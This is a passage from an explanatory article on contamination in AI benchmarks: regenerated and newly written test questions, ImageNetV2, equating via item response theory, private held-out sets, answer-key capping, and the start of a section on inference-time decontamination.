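The LeetCode half can serve as a rough control. Hong and colleagues chose it because models were unlikely to have seen these problems in mathematical form, whereas MATH is a well-known public benchmark. If memorisation caused most of the fall, scores should fall further on MATH. Averaged over the 33 models, they fell 9.9 points on MATH and 9.8 on LeetCode. This suggests that harder questions are the main cause, though it isn't decisive because models may have seen the LeetCode problems in their programming form.

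The results for individual questions give another reason to suspect the new questions rather than memorisation. Hong and colleagues counted how often a model solved the original question but at most one of its five new versions, the pattern expected from memorisation. On MATH, seven models, including ones as different as DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B, each had exactly seven such cases out of 115. If these are largely the same seven questions, which would be easy to check, their new versions are most likely faulty or much harder.

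*LPDS* (2026) deliberately varies the difficulty of templated questions while preserving their logic, using the GSM-Symbolic templates and two other collections. It adds more names and objects to the GSM-Symbolic templates but keeps their number ranges, so the shift towards larger numbers would still affect any comparison with GSM8K scores. The other two collections were never based on a fixed set of questions, so they have no originals for a model to memorise, but also no older scores for comparison.

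### How newer models do

High scores on regenerated questions are easier to interpret than drops in score. GPT-4o solved 94.9 percent of the new GSM-Symbolic versions, which it could not have done by recalling the answers to the originals, even if it had seen them. It might still have benefited from familiarity with this type of problem.

In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested Claude Opus 4.6, then a frontier model, along with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o on 1,000 of the GSM-Symbolic questions. It describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning scores are too near the maximum to distinguish strong models. A model that can solve almost every version would gain almost nothing from memorising the originals, so on grade-school arithmetic the dispute now mostly concerns older and smaller models.

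The rerun also examined the most widely shared result from 2024. Mirzadeh and colleagues had added a clause to each problem that was meant to be irrelevant, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. GPT-4o's score fell to 63.1 percent. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released these questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* used Claude Opus 4.6 to write similar clauses and found falls of almost the same size. It then used GPT-5.5 to check whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 of 945 passed. On the questions with those 117 clauses, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

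Most of the 2024 fall may therefore have come from questions that could reasonably be read in two ways. However, the filter was a language model, and it may have kept the clauses that language models most easily ignore. As the judge, Opus kept 36 percent of the clauses, compared with 12 percent for GPT-5.5, but the falls were still indistinguishable from zero.

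## Can newly written questions be made equivalent to the old ones?

Newly written questions avoid the artificial number ranges of a template, and at first no model can have memorised their answers. But most of them have no counterpart in the old benchmark, so researchers can't calculate fidelity question by question. Instead, they try to match the two sets overall, so that an uncontaminated model would get the same score on either.

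### Following the original recipe

The classic attempt comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that models have to sort into 1,000 categories. By 2019 researchers had competed on the same test images for almost ten years, and they might have settled on designs that happened to suit those images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the steps that had produced the first (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

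The researchers collected new photographs from Flickr, the same website as the original test images, uploaded in a similar period. Paid online workers saw the photographs in grids of 48 and selected those that belonged to a given category. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Models classify photographs with a high selection frequency more accurately. The researchers therefore chose ten new photographs per category so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test images.

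Every model did worse on the new set, typically by 11 to 14 points. The best fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet, a model from 2012, fell from 56.5 to 44.0. If overfitting to the old images were the cause, one would expect the newest models to fall furthest, since they came after the most rounds of selection. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably just slightly harder. Two other ways of choosing from the same pool of photographs gave very different results:

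| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the matched set should have been about as easy, or even slightly easier.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explained why the new images weren't equivalent to ImageNet's. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a photograph is. ImageNet's images had already passed a quality filter, while the new candidates came from a pool that was probably worse on average, so a high score for a new candidate is more likely to be luck than the same score for an ImageNet image. The researchers compare this to matching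 fair coins to coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads every time, the two groups have identical records, but about half of the fair coins will land tails on the next flip.

In a simplified version of the problem, they calculate how much of the matched set follows the intended distribution:

Share that follows the intended distribution = *n* / (*n* + α + β)

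Here *n* is the number of workers per photograph, and α and β describe the spread of quality in the pool. The rest of the set looks like the unfiltered pool. If α and β are both 2, ten workers give a share of 71 percent and forty give 91 percent.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image in both sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was now 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point fall remained. About 70 percent of the fall came from the matching procedure. The correction also weakened the argument against overfitting, because each point on the old set now corresponded to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one.

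The same bias can affect language benchmarks. Suppose an evaluator writes a pool of mostly hard questions, samples a few answers to each from a clean model, and keeps the questions whose success rates match the old benchmark. The selected questions will be harder than their measured success rates indicate. The evaluator can detect this by sampling new answers to the selected questions.

### GSM1k

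*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a counterpart to GSM8K. Human annotators saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a given number of steps. Other annotators solved it without seeing the intended solution, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. They also discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's, which guards against the larger numbers that complicate template-based tests. Of 2,108 initial problems, 1,205 remained. Paying the annotators cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 per remaining problem.

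The researchers checked the match in three ways:

- Nineteen people tried to spot the GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K. They succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k.
- Two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which could not have seen GSM8K in training, did about equally well on both sets.

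These checks would catch a large mismatch but not a small one. Scores in the timed test varied by about one problem from person to person, so 14 people were too few to reveal a difference in difficulty of a few percent. The largest version of GPT-2 solved 0.9 percent of GSM8K and 0.7 percent of GSM1k, and it would have failed almost every problem even if one set had been much harder.

Here are some of the results for 63 models, under the main prompt and an alternative with different worked examples. A negative fall means the model did better on GSM1k.

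| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Fall | Fall with alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

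Under the main prompt, 17 models had a statistically significant fall in score at the 5 percent level, and two had a significant rise. If the sets were equally hard and no model had an advantage on either, chance alone would produce about three significant differences. So some of the falls are surely real, but the size of any one of them is uncertain. For a model that solves three-quarters of the problems, the margin of error on the fall is about 3.4 points, and changing the prompt often shifts the fall by a similar amount.

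Phi-2 lost 20 points on the regenerated GSM-Symbolic questions but only 6 on GSM1k, where the answers were no larger than in GSM8K. The prompts and question sets differed, but this fits the view that larger numbers caused most of its drop on GSM-Symbolic.

The real falls may have several causes. Zhang and colleagues found that models which gave the text of GSM8K a higher probability tended to fall further, which suggests partial memorisation. But the relationship is loose, and Math-Shepherd fell by 7 points although it gave the text a fairly low probability. The researchers suspect that it learned GSM8K's reasoning patterns from a separate model that graded its solutions during training. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or picked the version of a model that did best on GSM8K. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that imperfectly matched questions would produce the same gap,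 and that these causes cannot be distinguished from scores alone.

The most capable models tested up to July 2024 showed almost no gap. Zhang and colleagues lean towards thinking that these models reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. They cite Mistral Large, the only model in its family without a gap, because Mistral is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from contamination. As with the regenerated questions, today's best models score too high for the comparison to be very informative.

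### Questions that nobody can tell apart

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set a stricter standard. They wrote new questions for part of TruthfulQA and called the result a retro-holdout, meaning a held-out set made after the benchmark's release. It had to pass four tests:

- Models from before TruthfulQA's release must find both sets equally hard.
- A small language model trained to tell the sets apart must do no better than chance.
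- The new questions must be as similar to each other in meaning as the old ones are.
- People who see two old questions and one new one must be unable to pick out the new one.

The final set of new questions passed its tests of similarity to the old ones. The trained classifier was right 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and people picked out the new question in 31.3 percent of 230 attempts, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. Some of the 20 newer models scored as much as 16 points lower on the new questions than on the old. Scores fell by 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

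GPT-4's scores on the old and new questions therefore differed greatly for TruthfulQA but not for GSM8K. One possible reason is that a capable model can work out an arithmetic answer it has not memorised, but must already have learned whether a popular belief is false.

However, a set passes these tests when they find no difference, and small or noisy tests often miss a real one. For two of the three older models, the margin of error on the difference in difficulty was 7 to 8 points, nearly as large as Mistral 7B's gap. Haimes and colleagues also expect a set to need many rounds of revision before it passes. A pass after that much revision is weaker evidence than a pass on a fresh test, because repeated attempts make it more likely that a set will pass by chance.

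The newly written version of TruthfulQA had to exclude the half that the benchmark's creators call adversarial. They made that half by discarding every question that a particular version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and nobody can apply the same filter to new questions because that version is no longer available.

Haimes and colleagues ran some of their tests on the 50 GSM1k problems that Zhang and colleagues had published, and a classifier could distinguish these problems from GSM8K problems slightly better than chance. This may overstate the difference between the two sets, because an earlier version of the GSM1k paper mistakenly printed some questions from a draft.

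Chai and colleagues found that leaked TruthfulQA questions also raise scores on unseen ones. Even a retro-holdout that perfectly matched the original questions would not detect that part of the inflation.

### How exam boards replace exposed questions

Exam boards have a similar problem, because candidates remember questions and pass them on. A new version of an exam, known as a form, may be harder or easier than the last, so exam boards measure the difference and adjust scores for it, a process called equating. They often measure the difference by including some of the same questions, called anchors, in both forms.

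The statistics usually come from item response theory, which *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes as estimating the abilities of test-takers and the properties of questions together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a test-taker has an ability θ and a question has a difficulty *b*, both on the same scale:

Chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − *b*)</sup>)

The odds of a correct answer are then e<sup>θ − *b*</sup>. If one group of test-takers has twice the odds of another on one question, it has twice the odds on every question.

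Suppose last year's models took an old form and this year's models took a new one, and both forms contained the same 20 anchors. To keep the arithmetic simple, let all the questions within each column be equally hard:

| | Other questions on the form | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's models, old form | 70% | 60% |
| This year's models, new form | 70% | 75% |

This year's models are better than last year's, even though each group scored 70 percent on its non-anchor questions. On the anchors, the odds of a correct answer doubled from 60:40, or 1.5, to 75:25, or 3. This year's models therefore have twice the odds of answering any question correctly. Last year's models had odds of 70:30, or 2.33, on the old questions, so this year's would have odds of 4.67, which is a score of 82 percent. They scored only 70 percent on the new questions because those are harder, so a score of 70 on the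 new form is equivalent to 82 on the old one.

### What happens if the anchors leak

This works only if equally able models from either group would do equally well on the anchors. Suppose there was no progress, the new form is as hard as the old one, and this year's models score 75 percent on the anchors only because the anchors leaked. The table would look the same. Equating would raise their score from 70 to 82 percent, restoring the inflation that the new questions had removed.

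This rules out using a contaminated benchmark's old questions as anchors, unless some of them stayed secret. Human testing has methods for finding questions that behave differently in different groups. According to *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), these include procedures for large international school assessments, such as PISA and TIMSS, that remove questions whose difficulty shifts in translation. Such methods would flag a leaked anchor if most of the others were clean, but if most had leaked, they would flag the clean ones instead.

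The standard methods also require comparing groups of equal ability. According to the same paper, this comparison is ill-defined for language models tested in different languages, because the language changes their overall performance. Contamination creates a similar difficulty because it raises the scores used to judge ability.

Researchers can use simulated data to test how well a method chooses anchors. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) did this for 315 prompts in ten languages. It made a known fraction of the prompts behave differently between languages, then counted how many of those prompts were among the 40 chosen anchors. A similar simulation in which some questions are leaked would show how much contamination a set of anchors can tolerate.

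### Using models as the link

An evaluator can also link two forms without any shared questions, by giving both to the same test-takers. This is hard to do with people, who tire and learn, but easy with models. ImageNetV2 is effectively an example. Recht and colleagues fitted a line to the scores of all their models:

New accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The line can be used in reverse to convert new scores to the old scale. It converts the best model's new score of 72.2 to 83.2, close to the 82.9 that model actually got on the old images, and AlexNet's 44.0 to 57.8, compared with its actual 56.5. Scores from the new test can therefore continue the old series, even though the new test was harder.

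They also showed why such a line can arise. If each model has a skill *s*, each image has a difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then accuracy is:

Accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. A second test set changes only μ and σ, so the models keep their order, and if the inverse of Φ is applied to their accuracies, plotting one set against the other gives a straight line. This is item response theory with a slightly different curve.

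However, the link must come from clean models. If every model's score on the old test were inflated by 5 points, the line would include that inflation and the conversion would add 5 points to every later score. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out such a constant effect.

Models that predate a benchmark cannot have been trained on it, but they are often too weak to help. In the Rasch model, the information an answer gives is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that it is correct. At GPT-2's success rate of 0.9 percent on GSM8K, an answer gives less than 4 percent of the information it would give at 50 percent. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps only questions that at least one model in its reference panel solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time, and uses them to define a difficulty scale on which newly generated questions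 can later be placed. If a new model falls outside the panel's range, the method generates questions near that model's level and extends the scale.

### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to 38 existing benchmarks and 179 models. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope α:

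Score = σ(α<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>))

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model. The fit used 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. It places GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65 on a scale where zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) builds a similar scale from benchmarks of 2024 to 2026. It connects them through models with scores from several periods, such as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has results on 17 of the 40 measures. This model cannot have trained on a benchmark from 2026, but if it had trained on the 2024 benchmarks, its scores on them would be too high, and the newer benchmarks would look harder than they are.

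Both scales assume that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. The researchers read this as weak evidence that companies specialise. A leak of one benchmark to one company would produce the same pattern. If a benchmark had leaked to everyone, it would appear easier in the fit.

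The scale also changes what the score means, because a position on it describes general capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to them. The index can track progress after individual benchmarks stop being useful, but it cannot show how much models have improved at grade-school arithmetic since 2021. Testing specialists usually reserve "equating" for forms written to the same specification and call looser comparisons "linking".

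### Benchmarks that keep changing

Continuously refreshed benchmarks need equating more than any others, because they produce a new version of the test every few months. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each appeared, so an evaluator can limit a model's test to problems published after its training data ends. The contest sites' difficulty ratings partly control for drift in difficulty, but they describe difficulty for people, and the topics still depend on what the contests set. Two models' scores are comparable if both models were tested on problems from the same dates, but if each was tested only on problems newer than its own training data, a difference in scores may come from the problems.

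LiveBench covers a wider range of tasks, with questions based on recent sources such as competitions, news and research papers. Its makers add harder tasks over time so that the benchmark can still distinguish between the best models. An unchanged model's score can therefore fall from one release to the next. Raw scores can be used to compare models on the same release, but not to measure progress between releases.

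*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, by Liang, Yu and colleagues, introduces ArxivRoll, which makes a new test every six months from recent research papers. A program generates questions that require the model to put shuffled sentences in order, restore missing sentences or identify which passage comes next. The researchers publish and retire the questions after one round of testing. To check stability, they generated the test 32 times from the same computer science papers, and the standard deviation of Llama3-8B's accuracy was less than one point.

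This check does not address drift between releases, because it used the same papers throughout, while in practice each release uses different ones. Llama3-8B also scored only about 24 to 32 percent, near the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, and guessing gives about the same score however hard the questions are.

Liang and colleagues measure overestimation by how far a model's results on public benchmarks exceed its results on the new private ones. They treat this measure as comparable only between models that took the same tests if it uses accuracy, and as comparable across periods for a fixed set of models if it uses rank. A model may also score higher on GSM8K than on a sentence-ordering task simply because it is better at arithmetic than at following the structure of a research paper.

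Some human exams, such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), are also refreshed benchmarks, with new problems every year. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that one model solved 58.5 percent of the AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7 percent of the 30 from 2025, which appeared after its training. The paper attributes the fall to harder problems, because the model finished its reasoning less often but was always right when it did. That is plausible, but half-remembering an old problem could also help a model finish, so the result does not settle why the score fell.

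The makers of these benchmarks could borrow the exam boards' method by running a fixed panel of older models on every release. These models cannot have trained on the new questions, and if their average score falls by 4 points, the release is about 4 points harder for models at their level. As the best models improve, newer ones have to join the panel, and each release then depends on a chain of comparisons. If every link has an independent error of 1 point, the nine links between the first release and the tenth have a combined error of 3 points.

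## Does keeping questions secret or capping the top score avoid the trade-off?

A held-out set consists of test questions that the benchmark's owners do not publish. Keeping questions secret seems to avoid the trade-off involved in rewriting them. The questions stay the same, so the benchmark still measures what it measured before, and a model cannot memorise answers that never reached its training data.

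However, questions that have already been published can't be made secret. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so anyone who wants a secret version must write new problems, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM1k, and then show that the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Secrecy therefore mainly protects future benchmarks, and even then it blocks only some of the ways a model can gain an unfair advantage.

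### What a held-out set leaves open

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types according to which remedy fails against each. They ask when the information reaches the model and, if it does so during training, what it is about.

| Type | What the model has | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, in any wording | A web page prints the robe problem with its solution | Keep the questions unpublished, or filter them out of the training data |
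| Derivative | The document behind the question | A private genetics test draws on published case reports | Ask questions that require combining several sources |
| Temporal | The event that settled the question | A model must predict which gene causes a disease, but trained on reports of the discovery | Ask about matters still unsettled when training ended |
| Distributional | The general pattern of such questions | A new word problem follows a very familiar template | Vary the names and numbers, or generate fresh questions |
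| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | A web search turns up the answer key | Restrict access and review what the model did |

Angulo and colleagues' central claim is that a held-out set prevents only direct contamination. This is partly true by definition, because they call contamination direct if holding the questions back would have prevented it, and derivative if not. By that rule, semantic duplicates made from a leaked question count as direct. The claim is also slightly too strong. Secrecy gives some protection against acquired answers too, because a model searching the web is less likely to find an answer key that nobody has published.

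How much the other routes matter depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. People invented the GSM8K problems, so there is no source document to read and no later event to learn about. Having read the published literature is a legitimate way to do well on a benchmark of medical knowledge, but it is contamination if the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can reason from a patient's symptoms to a diagnosis.

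For GSM8K, distributional contamination is the main concern that remains when questions are kept secret. Angulo and colleagues illustrate it with the drops in score on GSM-Symbolic, but noise and larger numbers may explain much of those drops. The gains that Spiesberger and colleagues found on questions with no duplicate in the training data are better evidence. Angulo and colleagues suggest that, before scoring, evaluators choose a set of changes meant to be harmless, then report results on both the original and changed questions. They treat a gap larger than chance as evidence of distributional contamination but not proof, which seems right because such changes can easily alter the difficulty.

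### Answers found during the test

A model that can search the web or read files may find the answer during the test, even if the questions are new and its training data is uncontaminated. Angulo and colleagues argue that a benchmark's owners cannot rule this out in advance, because it depends on what a particular model can access in a particular run. Whoever runs the test has to report the test conditions along with the score.

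Evaluators can block web search to keep models from finding leaked answers. This doesn't change what the robe problem measures, because grade-school arithmetic doesn't require search. But if a benchmark is supposed to measure how well a model researches a question, search is part of the ability being tested, and a test without it measures something closer to recall. A lower score after blocking is also hard to interpret, because the model has lost both the leaked answers and a useful tool. Evaluators can instead keep search in the test and review the search record afterwards, but someone then has to decide which pages revealed the answer and which merely helped.

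### Can outsiders apply the taxonomy?

Angulo and colleagues had two people who had not helped design the taxonomy apply it to 41 documents: 12 reports by developers on their own models, 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party reports. The coders picked one evaluation in each document and recorded whether the text fully reported, partly reported or omitted measures against each type of contamination. They also recorded three other facts about the test.

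The coders often disagreed. On the 29 documents in the main comparison, weighted Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items, with a median of 0.21. When one coder coded some documents twice, the two attempts agreed at 0.84.

Kappa was zero for derivative and distributional contamination because almost every rating was "absent", which overstates the disagreement. The coders gave the same rating to 79 percent of documents on both items. The disagreement about acquired contamination was more serious. The coders matched on only 55 percent of documents, and 10 of the 18 disagreements that remained after a clarification were about whether the type applied at all. Some of the disagreement across all items may have arisen because the coders judged different evaluations in 10 of the 35 documents they both included.

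One of the researchers then settled the disputed ratings for 38 documents. None fully reported measures against all five types, and only 5 percent did so for direct contamination. These figures probably understate what developers disclose, because the coders were told to judge only the first evaluation in each document and so did not count filtering described for later benchmarks.

The argument against relying on held-out sets is based on how information can reach a model, so it doesn't depend on this audit. But two evaluators who both report controlling for acquired contamination may well mean different things by it.

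### Do private benchmarks last longer?

If secrecy worked well, one might expect private benchmarks to stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested this on 60 text benchmarks, of which 56 were public and 4 private. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are near the highest score anyone has observed. Their index compares the best score with the fifth-best:

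*R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

Saturation index = e<sup>−*R*²</sup>

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five scores run from 98.2 to 99.2 percent. The researchers put the standard error at 3.4 points, which gives an *R* of 0.30 and an index of 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high. They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks. In their slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) list private test sets among the "myths", with "no protective effect" once people know what the questions are like.

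Four private benchmarks are far too few to support this. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the best possible result for secrecy, a simple count would not have favoured secrecy at the usual 5 percent threshold. Four benchmarks drawn at random from a group in which 29 of 60 are saturated have a 6 percent chance of all being unsaturated. Comparing the index values themselves is more sensitive, but it would still reveal only a very large difference.

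Saturation is also a poor measure of contamination. Models can bunch together at the top because they have mastered the task, which Akhtar and colleagues stress is good news. This would happen on public and private benchmarks alike, even if secrecy had prevented every leak. Contamination could also make a benchmark look less saturated, if some leading models had trained on the questions and pulled ahead of the others.

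To stop huge benchmarks from dominating the index, the researchers calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, so MATH-500 counts as having about 22. With all 500, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index would be 0.14, which they class as low. They report that such changes mostly preserve the order of the benchmarks, but only 18 percent of benchmarks stay in the same category. The formula also partly builds in one of their main findings, that larger test sets are less saturated, because a larger test set has a smaller standard error.

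Nobody appears to have published a larger comparison. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathers results on 2,273 benchmarks in a common format, which may now make such a comparison feasible, but someone would have to work out which benchmarks are private.

A more direct test compares two parts of the same benchmark. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how some evaluators publish only some of their tasks, so that a higher score on the public tasks reveals an advantage from their being public. If the evaluators divide the tasks at random, the two parts are equally hard apart from chance, which avoids the difficulty-matching problem that GSM1k faced. With 660 questions in each part and a model that solves 80 percent, the margin of error on the difference between the two scores is about 4 percentage points.

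But this comparison can't detect any advantage that carries over to the hidden part. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment, training on duplicates of one half of MuSR raised scores on both halves by about 20 points, so comparing the halves would have shown almost no sign of that training.

### What secrecy costs

Keeping questions secret prevents outsiders from correcting them. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and contamination. Critics can publish such problems when they can read the questions, as OpenAI did after finding tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject correct solutions. The holder of a secret set has to find every mistake alone. Until the holder corrects an error in the answer key, every model that answers that question correctly loses marks, and readers cannot tell this from real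 difficulty.

Keeping questions secret also requires trusting whoever holds them. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, points out that some organisations that run private benchmarks also sell services to the developers they rank, so they may be tempted to shape a test to suit their clients. The paper proposes keeping the questions private but publishing what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The proposal follows the example of the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose owner keeps live questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. This lets outsiders judge whether the test's design makes sense, though they still cannot check particular questions.

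The comparison with the SAT fails in one respect, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. A student leaves the exam room remembering a few questions at most. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, an evaluator has to send the full text of every question there, and the developer could store it all. The evaluator keeps the answer key, but the developer can pay experts to answer the questions. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate by Balloccu and colleagues that tests of closed models through their web interfaces have exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. Evaluators can avoid this exposure when they can download a model and run it themselves. Otherwise, they have to rely on a promise from the developer, which would gain the most from breaking it.

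### A benchmark with a ceiling

*CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026) generalises the coin toss that sets the robe problem's key at 3 or 4. The publisher alters each question so that several answers are acceptable, picks one at random and publishes only that one as the key. If a model hasn't seen the key, its expected score is at most 50 percent with two equally likely answers per question, and at most 25 percent with four.

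When the model is told to add 0 or 1, the answer key is still the true total about half the time. A publisher who wants to hide the true total can tell the model to add or subtract 1 instead. For multiple-choice questions, the model finds the correct option and then names one of the two options next to it, counting the first and last options as neighbours.

Suppose OpenAI had published GSM8K's 1,319 test problems this way, with two acceptable answers each. A clean model that can solve 80 percent of them would match the key on about half of those and score about 40 percent, so doubling its score gives an estimate of its original accuracy. A model that has memorised the whole key would score 100 percent, which a clean model could do only by extraordinary luck. A one-sided binomial test for contamination gives the probability that a model at the 50 percent ceiling would score at least as high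 as the tested model by chance. At the 5 percent level, 690 correct answers, or 52.3 percent, are enough to flag contamination.

Ishida and colleagues tested this by training several families of open models on the capped questions and answer keys. The models' scores rose above the ceiling, and larger models exceeded it after fewer passes through the data. The method also detected contamination when the models trained on English questions and took the test in other languages.

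Capping the top score can also reveal when a secret test leaks through its scores. In another experiment, the researchers started with three models that each scored 40 to 41 percent on a capped GSM8K. An automatic search merged their parameters in different ways, using only the total score for each attempt, without access to the answers. It eventually found a merged model that scored 56.5 percent. Keeping a test set on a private server therefore offers limited protection if people can submit models repeatedly.

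### When capping preserves rankings

Capping should put models in the same order as the original benchmark if their expected scores follow a straight line:

Expected capped score = *a* × original score + *b*

For the robe problem with two acceptable answers, *a* is 1/2 and *b* is about 0, because wrong totals rarely match the key. For a multiple-choice question with four options, *a* is 1/3 and *b* is 1/6 if a model's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options. Since *a* is positive, a better model has a higher expected score.

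This requires *a* and *b* to be the same for every model. If one model handles the extra instruction badly, or tends to choose wrong options that lead to the key, the models' ranking can change. Every question should also have the same number of acceptable answers and the same number of options. Otherwise, a model could make up for being worse overall by doing well on the questions where *a* is large. Ishida and colleagues found that capped scores closely tracked original scores in practice.

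Capping preserves the order of models only on average, because the coin tosses add noise. For GSM8K, Ishida and colleagues calculate that the standard deviation of the estimated accuracy rises from about 1.1 to 2.7 points, which they consider small compared with the usual gap between successive generations of leading models. But the loss of precision grows as models improve. With two acceptable answers, measuring a model that solves a share *p* of the questions as precisely as without capping takes (2 − *p*)/(1 − *p*) times as many questions. This is 6 times as many at 80 percent and 21 times at 95 percent, so capping is a bad choice for separating models that are all close to perfect.

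This defence would score poorly on fidelity. The clean model that solves 80 percent of the original questions gets the same result on only 60 percent of the capped ones, because coin tosses turn half of its successes into failures. But capping leaves the arithmetic in each question unchanged, and by that standard it preserves what the benchmark measures better than most rewrites do, although it adds a small test of following instructions.

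### What the ceiling cannot catch

A model can memorise part of the answer key and still score below the ceiling, so the contamination goes undetected. Suppose the same model has memorised 15 percent of the key, spread evenly over easy and hard questions. Its capped score rises from 40 to 49 percent, which is still below the ceiling. Doubling that gives an estimated accuracy of 98 percent, 18 points too high. Memorising 15 percent of the ordinary GSM8K answers would have raised its score by only 3 points, from 80 to 83. A leak too small to detect therefore distorts the result more with the cap than without it, because a memorised answer earns a full point on the capped version, while a correct answer the model worked out earns half a point on average. Ishida and colleagues propose an additional check for partial contamination, in which a trusted evaluator has limited access to the true answers.

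The ceiling also reveals only leaks of the random key. If someone capped GSM8K today, a model that remembered the original answer of 3 would still have to guess whether to add 0 or 1. It would stay below the ceiling, but its score would still benefit from the old leak. Shallow generalisation would also go undetected, because it helps a model find the true answer but not guess the random 0 or 1. Ishida and colleagues recommend capping a benchmark before it is first published, which is no longer possible for one that has been public for years.

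Even when the alarm detects a leak, it doesn't show what the model would have scored without one. Ishida and colleagues suggest that organisers keep the original answers and use them for a final test. But a model that has memorised 4 as the answer to the robe problem may repeat it when the correct answer is 3, so its final score could be lower than it would have been without the leak.

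## Can the model be corrected instead of the benchmark?

Inference-time decontamination intervenes in the model while it answers and leaves every question unchanged. Unlike secrecy or capping, it could work on a benchmark that has been public for years.

Most of these methods act on how a language model generates text. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible token a probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities. If a model has memorised a solution, it gives nearly all the probability to the solution's next token, so sampled answers stay close to the greedy one. Hou and colleagues found that a contaminated Llama 2's sampled answers stayed close to the greedy answer on leaked GSM8K questions but varied widely on other questions.

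### Discarding answers, blocking words and patching neurons

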